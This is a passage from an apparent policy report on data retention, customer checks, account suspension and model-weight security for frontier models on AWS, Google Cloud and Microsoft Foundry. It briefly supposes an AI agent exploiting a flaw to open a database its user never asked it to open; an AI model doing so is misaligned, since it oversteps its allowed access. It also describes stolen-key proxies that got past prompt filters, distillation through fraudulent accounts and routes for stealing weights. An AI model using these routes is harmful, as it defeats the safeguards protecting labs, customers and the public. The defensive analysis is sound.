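In July, Google Cloud told customers that a tamper-proof log would go to the lab's trust and safety team in real time. Customers had to turn on this sharing for each location where they used the model, and could turn it off again. If a customer's project was inside one of Google's security perimeters, sharing was blocked until the customer filed a support request. In October, Google Cloud still listed sharing among the steps for enabling Fable 5 and named the section of Anthropic's terms that required it.

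Anthropic was already telling customers in July that their data stayed with Google, so a delay in updating one document does not explain the conflict. In August, Google Cloud said that Google ran automated tools on the logged data, but it now says that "Google and Model Providers" do, which fits the possibility that Anthropic analyses the logs inside Google's cloud. Alternatively, Google's switch may still exist but no longer serve its purpose, as happened with `provider_data_share` on Bedrock.

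Google's account deserves more weight than the other for now because it describes a working control, what passes through it and how to block it. Customers of the Google-managed service should assume Anthropic can receive their Fable 5 prompts until one of the companies confirms otherwise in writing. Google's sharing requirement names only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so customers using Fable 5.1 or 5.2 should ask about those models separately.

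### OpenAI's August policy

On 19 August 2026, OpenAI said it would continue to offer zero data retention for its most advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's 30-day retention rule. OpenAI made the same contrast without naming Anthropic, saying that "some recent frontier-model deployments" had required customers to let their AI provider keep sensitive content.

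OpenAI's alternative was Private Safety Processing, the automated system for finding patterns across requests. The customer could keep the prompts and outputs on infrastructure it controlled. OpenAI was also developing an option to store them on its own infrastructure, encrypted with keys that only the customer held. OpenAI employees would not see the content under either option, even after an alert. A customer that thought OpenAI had made a mistake could send it the relevant content and appeal.

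When OpenAI published the policy, it was testing the system with early customers and planned to start the wider rollout and publish a technical paper in September. It still makes one exception to zero retention, storing images that may show child sexual abuse so that its staff can review and report them, as US law requires.

The August policy covers customers of OpenAI's own API and doesn't automatically apply when they use a host. On Bedrock, AWS keeps flagged OpenAI traffic for up to 30 days unless it grants an eligible customer full zero retention. Google logs everything sent to or received from OpenAI's flagship models for up to 30 days by default, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. A customer can ask Google to exempt a specific project, and Google passes the request to OpenAI, which decides. An approval OpenAI has already given for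 its own API doesn't cover use through Google.

A company could therefore have zero retention with OpenAI, move the same software to Google Cloud to simplify its billing, and find that Google now stores its prompts for 30 days. Google says it keeps these logs in the United States, but it also tells customers that it stores Advanced AI logs in whichever region they choose. Both statements would be true if customers could run OpenAI's models only in the United States, but a European buyer should check where the logs are stored before sending personal data.

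These rules also help indicate who operates OpenAI's models on Google Cloud, which is still unsettled. Google says that it processes the requests and keeps the logs, so it is more likely that Google operates them than that OpenAI does.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, from September to December

Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, alongside Claude Fable 5.1. The Stack pointed out that customers who hold the data in their own cloud must still store it in a form that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

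More than 100 organisations helped to design the programme, including eight members of a group for security chiefs at large US financial institutions. According to the group's chief executive, quoted by Help Net Security, those eight had to work out who holds the data, who holds the keys, what automated review can see, and when a person may look. Customers told Anthropic it was hard to add another trusted data vendor. Many also work under rules on who may read legally privileged documents, inside financial information or reports on drug safety, so they wanted their own cleared staff to review any flags.

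The programme has three optional parts: storage in the customer's own cloud account, encryption with the customer's own keys, and fully automated review by the provider. Anthropic doesn't charge for them, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing and reading the data.

Anthropic released the programme as a public beta in late November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported the release on 23 November, and Anthropic had deployed the programme to its first customers by the next day, according to *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (Europa Press, 2026). The beta is open only to eligible organisations, and support for Microsoft's Foundry is still to come.

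When the automated systems find a worrying pattern, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The customer's security team can collect it from the customer's storage or feed it into the software that gathers its other security alerts. The Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so the team must look those up in the stored records. Once the data is in the customer's storage, neither Anthropic nor the host keeps a copy, and their employees cannot access it.

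Who runs the automated search depends on the platform. Pogorelec reported that the host runs it on Bedrock and in the Google-managed service, and that all the data stays in the host's environment. A customer that joins the programme on Google Cloud should therefore avoid the disputed sharing with Anthropic. Having the host run the search differs from the design one bank praised in September, in which the bank kept its data "while Anthropic operates the detection". On Bedrock, Anthropic now sets the requirement, AWS runs the search, and the bank stores the records and investigates the flags.

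Fable 5.2 became a covered model on 9 November, and Anthropic extended its interim zero-retention arrangement to it for eligible customers. Anthropic offers the arrangement for customers' "own internal business applications" and may change or withdraw it, including in response to misuse. The insurer could probably use it for a tool that helps its staff summarise claim files. An assistant that answers policyholders directly looks less like an internal application, so the insurer would need to ask whether it qualifies.

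AWS plans to store all Fable traffic for up to 30 days once the arrangement ends on Bedrock on 31 December. AWS published that date before Fable 5.2 came out, and Anthropic gives no end date. If AWS keeps to that date, customers will have had little more than five weeks from the start of the beta to set up their own storage.

### What each platform stores in December 2026

The table shows each platform's usual rules, before any exemption, and omits the rules for images that appear to show child sexual abuse. "Flagship" OpenAI models on Google Cloud are the four families that Google labels Advanced AI.

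| Model and platform | What the operator stores | How long | Who may read it | Exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Fable on Bedrock** | All prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days | AWS employees | Zero retention for customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
| **Older Claude models on Bedrock** | Nothing | Not applicable | Nobody | Not needed |
| **OpenAI models on Bedrock** | Traffic that classifiers flag, except for some open-weight models | Up to 30 days | Automated systems only | Full zero retention for eligible customers |
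| **Claude Fable on Google Cloud, Google-managed** | All prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days | Google employees, for flagged prompts; Anthropic, according to Google | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, or zero retention with Anthropic's approval |
| **OpenAI flagship models on Google Cloud** | All prompts, files and outputs | Up to 30 days | Google employees, for flagged prompts | Zero retention for a project, with OpenAI's approval |
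| **Google Frontier Models on Google Cloud** | Prompts and outputs, inside the customer's environment | Up to 30 days | Google employees, for flagged prompts | No human review for customers with a master agreement |
| **Google's other models on Google Cloud** | Prompts, after a classifier finds something suspicious | Up to 90 days | Google employees | No logging for customers with a master agreement |
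| **Claude Fable in Microsoft Foundry** | All prompts and outputs | 30 days; up to two years if flagged | A small group of Anthropic reviewers, for flagged content | Interim zero retention for eligible customers |
| **OpenAI models in Microsoft Foundry** | Prompts and outputs for abuse monitoring | Up to 30 days as of 2024; unconfirmed since | Microsoft employees | Microsoft may approve an opt-out from storage and human review |

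In Foundry, Anthropic sets retention for each Azure subscription, so a customer with zero retention needs a separate subscription to use Fable under the standard rules. Anthropic lets only a small group of approved reviewers read retained content, typically after its automated systems have flagged it, and records each time they do so in a log that the reviewers cannot alter.

On the services it operates, Anthropic may still keep some data from customers with zero retention, because the arrangement doesn't cover every feature. Anthropic keeps batch jobs, in which a customer submits many requests for later processing, for 29 days, and it keeps uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire. It doesn't block these features for customers with zero retention, so a developer can have data retained simply by using one.

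### Stolen keys, rogue staff and dishonest customers

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards should work best when the customer is the victim. Suppose a thief steals one of the insurer's access keys and spends several nights using Fable to plan break-ins at other companies. The automated search flags the pattern and creates a Safety Case. The insurer's security team can compare the case with login records, see that no employee was working at those hours, and cancel the key.

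The design also gives thieves a new target, because the insurer keeps a rolling record of everything its staff and software send to the model. Paige Thompson deleted evidence from her victims' logs, and a thief with broad enough access could do the same to these records or copy the prompts. The insurer can reduce this risk by keeping the records in a separate cloud account that its everyday access keys don't unlock.

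Rogue employees are a similar case, but their role matters. A claims clerk who uses the model to write convincing fraudulent claims has no control over the alerts and may not know they exist. But if the rogue employee is the administrator who receives the alerts or manages the encryption keys, the insurer needs a second person to receive the alerts as well. Banks already divide such duties among staff, but smaller companies often have one person who handles them all. The alerts are also useful when nobody intends harm, such as when an AI agent exploits a software flaw to get into a database that its user never asked it to open.

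When the customer is the abuser, the alerts could even help it, because each one shows which behaviour the system has noticed, and a careful abuser could adjust its methods until the alerts stopped. The abuser also controls the records. On services that Anthropic operates, a customer that uses its own encryption key can disable that key, and within about an hour Anthropic can no longer decrypt the data, according to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*. Anthropic can preserve some data outside the customer's key, but that data may not include the conversation an investigator needs.

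How much this matters depends on who gets into the programme. A shell company that opened an account last week is unlikely to qualify, so the ordinary 30-day rule would apply to it and the host or Anthropic would hold the records. It is harder to screen out a well-known company whose managers tolerate misuse, or a legitimate software firm whose clients misuse the model. Anthropic already lets some firms offer the interim zero-retention arrangement to business customers of their Claude-based products, and it is working to support such products in the full programme. A flag might then go to the software firm, to its client or to both, and either might assume the other was dealing with it.

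Under the interim arrangement, Anthropic's real-time classifiers, usage policy and enforcement systems still apply to all traffic, so some checks do not depend on the customer's honesty. These can catch a customer who makes plainly dangerous requests, but they are weaker against misuse spread over many requests that each look harmless.

OpenAI's design handles a dishonest customer better, because OpenAI learns the category and severity of each alert and can suspend an account without reading any prompts. But it is also more likely to punish an innocent customer. A bank testing its own defences could trigger the same severe alert as a criminal gang, and OpenAI would have to tell them apart without seeing what either had written. The bank could appeal by sending the prompts, if its confidentiality rules allowed it.

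Combining the two designs would cover more cases. Customers could handle most alerts themselves. For the most serious alerts, such as those about suspected work on biological weapons, the service operator would also receive the category and severity and could ask what the customer had found. On Bedrock that operator would be AWS, which already asks customers to investigate suspected abuse and report back. Anthropic would still depend on AWS to tell it when a customer gave an unconvincing answer or none.

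## Customer checks, stolen credentials and account suspension

A company that closes an abusive account needs to know who held it to stop the same people from opening another. On a host-operated service, the host has the billing details and the power to suspend accounts, while the lab writes many of the rules on who may use its models. Neither asks an ordinary customer for much information at sign-up.

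### Opening an account

AWS customers can call most models on Bedrock without first requesting access. In October 2025, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025) announced that models would be on by default in all its commercial regions. Customers agree to the lab's licence terms by calling the model.

Claude is the exception because Anthropic requires new customers to submit a form, according to AWS's *Request access to models*. They must give their company name, website, industry and intended use, and state whether the users will be inside or outside the company. Students and solo developers can give a GitHub profile instead of a company website. AWS grants access as soon as a customer submits the form, so nobody can have reviewed the answers first. The answers may still help an investigator later, although AWS does not say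 who reads them.

The form also has a large gap, because customers who call Claude through the `bedrock-mantle` entry point don't have to fill it in. AWS gives no reason for the exemption. The stated policy is stricter in AWS GovCloud, where AWS tells customers that their answers determine whether they get access.

Google Cloud asks Fable 5 customers on its standard online terms about their company and intended use, and has them accept Anthropic's terms. Customers with a negotiated private offer accept that offer instead. Anthropic asks similar questions on Claude Platform on AWS. A shell company could answer all of these questions in a few minutes, and none of the steps requires an identity document, though Anthropic reportedly asks for government-issued ID when it finds an account suspicious.

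### Country and ownership rules

Anthropic doesn't sell to customers in China and some other countries. In September 2025 it extended the ban to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries, wherever the organisation itself operates (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). The rule also affects customers who access Anthropic's models through third-party clouds, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*.

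AWS enforces Anthropic's country restrictions. According to AWS's *How do I enable access to Anthropic Claude models on Amazon Bedrock?*, the customer's account and billing address must be in a country Anthropic supports, and requests from elsewhere can produce an error message. But a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could meet this requirement with its Singapore billing address, and the form for Claude has no question about who owns the customer.

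Some companies have used this gap. The Free Press Journal, citing a Financial Times investigation, reported that Ant Financial gave employees corporate Claude accounts linked to its Singapore entity, and that ByteDance reimbursed engineers for personal subscriptions used through virtual private networks. Other companies used foreign subsidiaries and cloud services, including Microsoft's Azure. These practices reportedly broke Anthropic's terms of service but not US or Chinese law.

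Access to traffic isn't enough to enforce an ownership rule. Anthropic itself runs Claude in Microsoft's Foundry on Azure, but a request to fix code reveals little about who owns the company that sent it. Anthropic has therefore turned to indirect signs, such as the time zone on a user's computer, and says it works with partners to find and ban accounts that break its rules. A host can check ownership more easily because it has the customer's contract and payment history. But neither AWS's access instructions nor Google Cloud's steps for enabling Fable 5 include such a check, so enforcement seems to start only after someone becomes suspicious.

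In June 2026 a US government export control order barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order reached the company at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Late the same day, AWS said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

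A lab can therefore get a host to act on a whole model within hours, at least when a government order backs the request. The published rules give much less detail on how a lab would remove a single customer.

### Who can suspend a customer

When AWS detects possible abuse on Bedrock, it may email the address on the customer's account and ask for an explanation. AWS may suspend the customer's access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer has broken the rules or doesn't reply. At Google Cloud, authorised employees may assess flagged prompts and contact the customer. If the customer doesn't deal with the problem, or the abuse is severe or keeps happening, Google may suspend or terminate access to its AI platform or to Google Cloud services more widely.

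Losing access to Google Cloud could shut down the insurer's website and customer database as well as its claims assistant. Google's staff might reasonably hesitate to cut off a large business over a few flagged prompts. Suspending access to one model, which AWS explicitly allows for, is a milder penalty, so it is easier to use early.

Like the automated alerts in Anthropic's programme, an email to the account holder helps an honest customer whose keys were stolen but tips off a dishonest one. The email may also go unread, for example if the address belongs to an administrator who has left the company.

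Anthropic says its enforcement systems apply to all traffic to its covered models on every platform. But on Bedrock it controls no customer accounts and apparently sees no prompts, so it would have to ask AWS to act. AWS looks for violations of the labs' usage policies as well as its own, which gives it grounds to agree. However, neither AWS's nor Google's abuse-detection rules commit the host to suspending a customer the lab has banned, or to telling the lab when the host suspends a customer. The companies may have settled both points in private contracts. Under the published terms, an organisation that Anthropic banned from its own service could open a Bedrock account and keep using Anthropic's models until AWS detected it independently.

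Even with such a commitment, someone would have to match accounts across companies. AWS identifies a customer by a 12-digit account number, Google by a project and Microsoft by a subscription, while the lab may have only an email address and a company name.

### Identity checks for security work

Anthropic does connect these accounts for customers who want looser safeguards. Security professionals often need to do things that its classifiers block, such as analysing malware or proving that a vulnerability is real. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers approved customers three levels of relaxed cybersecurity safeguards on recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models.

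| Tier | Work it covers | Who may apply | What applicants must show | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Defense Access** | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Photo ID and possibly a live selfie; organisations also give their registration number | None by default | Two days |
| **Red Team Access** | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | Also evidence of the team's or firm's security work | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
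| **Specialized Access** | Attack tests on critical systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | Also authority to test such systems; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government | 25 | None |

Applicants for the top two tiers must also attest that they run background checks on staff and that staff work on devices the organisation controls. In an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic also considers the risk that someone could compel an organisation to hand over access, and promises more caution with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Approved firms need separate permission to use the access on a client's behalf, and Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let a firm's customers prompt the model themselves.

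An applicant that uses a host proves that it administers its cloud account by running a command inside it. The applicant can link up to ten AWS accounts or Google Cloud projects to its Anthropic organisation. Anthropic then knows which accounts belong together and can narrow or withdraw the extra access on all of them. This solves the matching problem only for customers who volunteer, and a criminal group that is content with an ordinary model has no reason to link its accounts.

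Anthropic at first offered the programme on Microsoft Foundry but not on Bedrock or Google's platform. Google Cloud stated in an earlier version of its rules that it did not support the programme, but its current rules direct customers to the enrolment process, and Anthropic lists all three tiers on Google Cloud. Customers of the Google-managed service must turn on data sharing with Anthropic to take part, which supports Google's side of the disagreement over whether Anthropic can receive their prompts.

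On Bedrock, the programme is open only to organisations already exempt from data retention. Anthropic explains that Bedrock "doesn't yet support human review of automated safety flags", which the programme requires by default. Anthropic normally wants records from these customers to monitor for harmful use, but on Bedrock only customers whose prompts nobody keeps can get the looser safeguards. Those customers have, however, been screened twice, for the exemption and for the programme. Anthropic's explanation seems inconsistent with AWS's statement that its employees may review flagged Fable traffic, though AWS may have set up that review for Fable but not for the models in the programme.

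### Who can use Mythos

Anthropic's list of covered models still describes Mythos as available only to approved partners, but that group has widened because every tier of the verification programme now includes Mythos 5.1 and 5.2. An approved partner may be a bank or an individual who looks for software bugs and has a passport and a paid subscription.

Mythos becomes available on the hosts' platforms about five business days after Anthropic approves the customer. A customer with a committed contract fills in another form and accepts a private offer in the host's marketplace before Anthropic provides the model. Anthropic therefore controls who gets its most dangerous model even when the host takes the payment, but it has no comparable control over ordinary Claude models on Bedrock.

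Approving an organisation doesn't determine who inside it or connected to it will use the model. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. The group had used the model regularly since then and demonstrated it live to Bloomberg, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the group got in partly through one member's job at a third-party contractor.

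Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". According to The Next Web, it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor. The live demonstration makes it likely that the outsiders did reach the model, but the claim that they did not use it for cyberattacks comes from one unnamed person. These reports do not implicate a host, but a host's staff and contractors also work close to the model. Limits on named users, such as the 75 seats in Red Team Access, reduce this risk only if each approved organisation stops its people from sharing their access.

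### Stolen cloud credentials

Stolen credentials defeat most sign-up checks, because the thief operates under the victim's name, country and payment method. On Bedrock, the thief also benefits from the victim's completed form on the intended use of Claude. One submission can cover every account in an AWS organisation, so a thief who gets into any of them may never have to fill in the form.

Sysdig, a cloud security company, described this crime in May 2024 and named it "LLMjacking". Attackers had broken into a web application through a known flaw, stolen its owner's cloud credentials and searched for AI models to run. Their script could test credentials for ten AI services, including Bedrock. It sent deliberately faulty requests, which incurred no charge, and the error messages showed whether the account could use a model. It also checked whether the victim was logging prompts. The attackers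 apparently planned to sell access through a proxy, a server that passes on buyers' requests without revealing the stolen credentials to the buyers.

Sysdig calculated that a thief who used a victim's full quota could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. By September 2024 it had raised the figure to more than $100,000 for Claude 3 Opus, an expensive model at the time. Both figures are worst-case estimates based on quotas and list prices, not what a typical victim paid. Sysdig also linked some of the demand for stolen access to people in countries under sanctions, who could not buy access legally.

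In a case that Sysdig published in February 2026, an attacker found credentials in publicly readable storage and had administrator control of an AWS account in less than ten minutes, apparently with help from AI. The attacker then ran several models on Bedrock, including Claude. An attacker with that much control could also delete the victim's logs, as Paige Thompson did.

Short-lived credentials are a good defence. Anthropic already limits API keys for Defense Access to seven days, so a stolen key stops working within a week. From 15 December 2026 it will not accept long-lived keys for that tier, and it will require phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication. In the top two tiers, customers of Anthropic's own console must already turn API keys off. These rules don't apply to ordinary customers, many of whom will probably leave such protections off, as Snowflake's customers did.

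### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate content that broke its rules. The customers, several of them American companies, were paying for OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service. Microsoft said the group that stole the keys had scraped exposed credentials from public websites.

The group's business relied on software called de3u, which let people with no programming skill request images from OpenAI's DALL-E model, and a proxy that passed the requests to Microsoft with the stolen keys attached. De3u also helped users get around prompt filters. Microsoft, which calls the network Storm-2139, later classified its members as creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and sold them, and users who made the images. Many of the images were sexual and showed celebrities who had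 not consented.

Microsoft cut off the group's access, added safeguards and, in December 2024, sued ten unnamed people in federal court in the Eastern District of Virginia. The case stayed sealed until January 2025 so that the defendants would have no warning. The court granted a temporary restraining order and later a preliminary injunction, and allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft used the seizure to disrupt the service and collect evidence about who was involved and how they made money.

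Some members of the group responded to the seizure and the unsealed court papers by emailing Microsoft's lawyers to blame other members. Others posted the lawyers' names, photographs and personal details online. In February 2025, Microsoft amended its complaint to name four developers, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

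This is the clearest example of a host handling misuse of another company's model from detection to court. Microsoft could do it because it had the traffic, the customer accounts and the computers that the group was abusing. OpenAI, which receives no prompts from Azure, could hardly have found the group on its own. But Microsoft was looking for content that broke its rules. If the group had sold the same stolen access to people writing school essays, the first sign of the theft might have been a customer's bill. A lawsuit also works better against a group with a website to seize than against thousands of small, unconnected thieves.

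### Resellers and the copying of models

Some people seek hidden access because they want the model's answers in bulk. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, and can gain some of the stronger model's abilities without access to its weights. Labs distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but forbid competitors from distilling them.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 per account, which a small software firm could produce in a week. According to Anthropic, resellers ran large networks of accounts across its own API and third-party clouds, mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers, and replaced each account that it banned. That same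 month, OpenAI told a US House committee that people linked to DeepSeek had used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from.

Anthropic later made a similar accusation in a letter to US senators, saying that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab had used thousands of fake accounts to generate tens of millions of interactions, according to the Free Press Journal. Labs have commercial reasons to accuse rivals of copying, and outsiders can't inspect the account records behind these claims. But the alleged methods match what Financial Times journalists found about Chinese companies' access to Claude.

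Hosts can help most by looking for accounts that share payment cards, addresses or sign-up patterns, since a lab can't see those details for customers on Bedrock. They also decide who may resell their services. Google Cloud's safety addendum for "Advanced AI" models requires official resellers to impose equivalent obligations on their own customers and to give Google the right to enforce them directly. This is useful when a consultancy resells Claude to a hospital, but it does little about unofficial "transfer stations" that relay requests from China through Claude accounts abroad, because they have no reseller agreement with Google.

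### Proposals to make cloud companies identify customers

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) also draws on banks' duty to check their customers, known as "know your customer". It proposes a similar duty for companies that rent out computing power. At the time, US cloud companies did not have to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI chips. Under the proposal, they would verify any customer above a set amount of computing, keep records, watch for fraud, and report customers who fit a high-risk profile defined by the government.

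A cloud company can cut off a customer's access at any moment, whereas the seller of a physical chip can't take it back or control its use once it has been exported. Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, therefore opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers and favoured targeted restrictions on named organisations. They also argued that a ban would send customers to less regulated countries and encourage China to build its own capacity.

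The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposed rule on reporting large training runs would also have required US cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, including those who came through foreign resellers. Many technology companies objected to the burden. The department had not finalized the rule when the Trump administration revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement. The identity checks also rested on an order Trump had signed in January 2021, so part of their legal basis survived, but the revocation left the hosts without the federal identification duty that the rule would have created.

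Even a final rule of this kind would have done little about misuse of finished models. Egan and Heim supported an initial reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, which only the largest training runs would reach. If a criminal group generated a billion tokens, or word fragments, of phishing emails with a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, it would need about 2 × 10^20 operations, at roughly two operations per parameter per token. That is about 500,000 times below the threshold. Egan and Heim's first proposal did not cover running models, although they noted that overseeing this might become useful later.

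The high threshold was also their main answer to objections about cost and privacy. It would exempt almost all customers, and cloud companies already record computing use for billing, so measuring it would require no new surveillance. To catch customers who split their work among several companies, Heim and Egan suggested a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which would let companies identify shared customers near the threshold without disclosing the rest of their customer lists. The same method could help a lab and a host find out whether they had both banned the same organisation, if they held matching identifiers for it.

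These answers are much weaker for a rule that covers everyone who calls a powerful model. Such a rule would create large collections of passports and selfies for thieves to target, and it would end anonymous use by people with good reasons for it, such as journalists in repressive countries. It would also miss two of the main routes around existing checks. A thief with the insurer's keys would appear to be the verified insurer. Ant's Singapore entity could truthfully prove that it was a Singapore company, so the host would have to trace its ownership to catch it, as banks do when a company opens an account.

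Anthropic aims to decide on applications for the lightest tier of its programme in two days, but high demand has already pushed reviews for the next tier past their two-week target. AWS could probably check the business registration number, and perhaps the majority owner, of each of the more than 100,000 organisations on Bedrock, but it could not examine them all as closely as Anthropic examines a team that wants to write exploits. Close checks are more practical for customers who ask for looser safeguards or the strongest models, and these are roughly the customers Anthropic now checks closely.

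## Protecting model weights in another company's data centres

Suspending an account doesn't stop someone who has copied the model's weights. They can run the model on other machines, without classifiers, a usage policy or a host that could intervene. Selling through a host increases the number of places from which the weights could be stolen, because the host needs a working copy wherever it runs the model.

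Claude Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, a restricted model, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anyone who stole Fable's weights from a cloud host would therefore also have Mythos 5, without Fable's classifiers.

### From the lab's storage to the host's chips

The lab encrypts the weights and sends them to the host. The host stores a copy in each region where it will run the model, and normally keeps it encrypted on disk. When it starts a server, it loads the weights into the memory of accelerators, the chips that do the model's arithmetic. A large model doesn't fit on one, so the host spreads it over several. Ordinary accelerators can't compute efficiently with encrypted numbers, so the weights stay unencrypted in memory while the server runs. When the host retires the model, it has to delete the copies in every region, including any backups.

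The table shows who would normally hold the keys and who could copy the file. It is inferred from who operates each kind of service, so a particular contract may differ.

| Step | Host-operated service | Lab-operated service on the host's machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Transfer** | The lab encrypts the file, but the host must be able to decrypt it. Staff with enough access at either company could copy it. | The lab moves the file into an account it controls. Its own staff are the main risk. |
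| **Storage** | The host holds the keys. Its administrators could copy the file unless its systems prevent them. | The lab decides who may use the keys, although the host may run the service that stores them. |
| **Use in memory** | The host's software handles the readable weights. Anyone who can change that software or read the memory could copy them. | The lab's software handles the readable weights, but the host controls the hardware underneath. |
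| **Deletion** | The host deletes the file, and the lab has to take its word for it. | The lab deletes the file, and the host wipes or destroys old disks. |

A lab could rely less on the host's assurances if it kept the encryption key itself. Destroying the key would make every encrypted copy useless, including forgotten backups, but it would not affect an unencrypted copy made while the weights were readable. The host may also keep the weights longer than the lab would. Google sets its own retirement dates for the Claude models it operates, so it may still need a model's weights after Anthropic has stopped serving that model itself.

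Model weights are large files, which makes them slow to steal over a network. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter. Servers that send a million answers a day, at four kilobytes each, send only four gigabytes. If the operator capped outgoing traffic at ten times that amount, a thief would need 25 days to send out the weights, even if the servers sent no answers during that time. Anthropic included limits of this kind in the protections it activated in May 2025. A cap doesn't prevent someone from stealing a disk that holds the weights, and on a host-operated service only the host can set one.

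### Bedrock's closed accounts

AWS keeps the models on Bedrock in "model deployment accounts". There is one for each lab in each region, according to AWS's *Data protection*, and the Bedrock team owns and operates them. After a lab delivers a model, AWS makes a "deep copy" of the lab's inference and training software in these accounts. The lab has no access to the accounts, so it can't read customers' prompts or Bedrock's logs.

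This arrangement protects the customer from the lab, but it does not by itself protect the lab from AWS. It also makes the lab's protection harder to check, because a lab that cannot enter the account cannot see who else has entered it. If an AWS engineer opened the OpenAI account, OpenAI would learn about it only if AWS told it.

AWS addresses the risk from its own staff with "zero operator access", which OpenAI says protects its models on Bedrock. Engineers who run a large online service can usually sign in to its machines to find faults, and those with full administrator rights can often read whatever is in memory. Zero operator access, a design associated with Bedrock's newer inference system, Mantle, prevents anyone from gaining access this way.

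Mantle builds on an older AWS technology called Nitro, which separates customers' virtual machines from the people who run the data centre. A commenter on an essay by Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that Nitro has no equivalent of a "root" user, the account with full control on most computers. The commenter also quoted a review of the design by the security company NCC Group, which found "no gaps in the Nitro System that would compromise these security claims".

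Nitro protects an account from outsiders, including AWS's data-centre staff, but the account's owner can normally sign in to its machines. On Bedrock, that owner is the Bedrock team, so Nitro alone would not keep Bedrock's engineers away from a lab's weights. Mantle has to shut out the owner too, which in practice means running machines with no remote login and changing them only by releasing new software. To fix a fault, an engineer has to write a new version and get it through the release process, where colleagues and automated checks can stop it.

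A machine that nobody can log in to is a strong defence against one dishonest engineer, but a much weaker one against AWS itself. AWS writes the software, signs it and decides when to install it, so it could release a version that copies the weights. The stored file from which the machine loads the model also needs its own safeguards. Bedrock still has an older entry point, `bedrock-runtime`, and a lab whose model is available through both would want to ask AWS whether the same restrictions apply to each.

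### How a lab could check a machine it cannot enter

Confidential computing is meant to reduce the need to trust the host. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts whatever leaves it, so that the host's other software cannot read what is inside. Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which software is running in that area before sending it anything secret. For model weights, the process could go like this:

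1. The lab encrypts the weights and gives the host the encrypted file. The lab keeps the key on a server that it controls.
2. The host starts a machine with a protected area. As the machine loads each piece of software, the hardware calculates a fingerprint of it, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software.
3. The lab's server sends a random number. The processor combines it with the fingerprints and signs the result with a secret key that belongs to that chip.
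4. The lab's server checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, which shows that the chip is genuine. It checks the random number, which shows that the answer is new rather than a recording, and compares the fingerprints with those of software the lab has approved.
5. If everything matches, the server sends the decryption key in a form that only that protected area can open. The machine decrypts the weights inside it and starts answering prompts.

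If an engineer at the host changed the software to also write the weights to disk, the software's fingerprint would change and the lab's server would not send the key, so the host couldn't decrypt the weights.

A successful check proves that a genuine chip loaded approved software, but not that the software is free of bugs. An attacker who found a bug could get in through code that the lab had approved. The accelerators and the connections between them also need protection, because the weights are there most of the time rather than in the main processor.

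Hardware flaws are a more serious problem, because the whole process depends on the chip's own secret staying hidden. Researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from protected areas, in some cases by attaching equipment to the memory. Chip makers often exclude such physical attacks from what they promise their chips will withstand. Remote attackers can't carry them out, but the lab is trying to guard against the host's technicians, who can.

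Inference software changes often, and every new version has a new fingerprint, so someone has to approve each one. If the host alone approves new versions, attestation shows only that the machine is running software the host chose. If the lab has to approve them, its engineers need to read the host's code, and an urgent security fix may have to wait for them. A reasonable split would let the host change most of its system freely but require both companies to sign changes to the small part that handles the decrypted weights. Keeping that part small would make it easier for the lab to review.

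### What the companies use and what they have only planned

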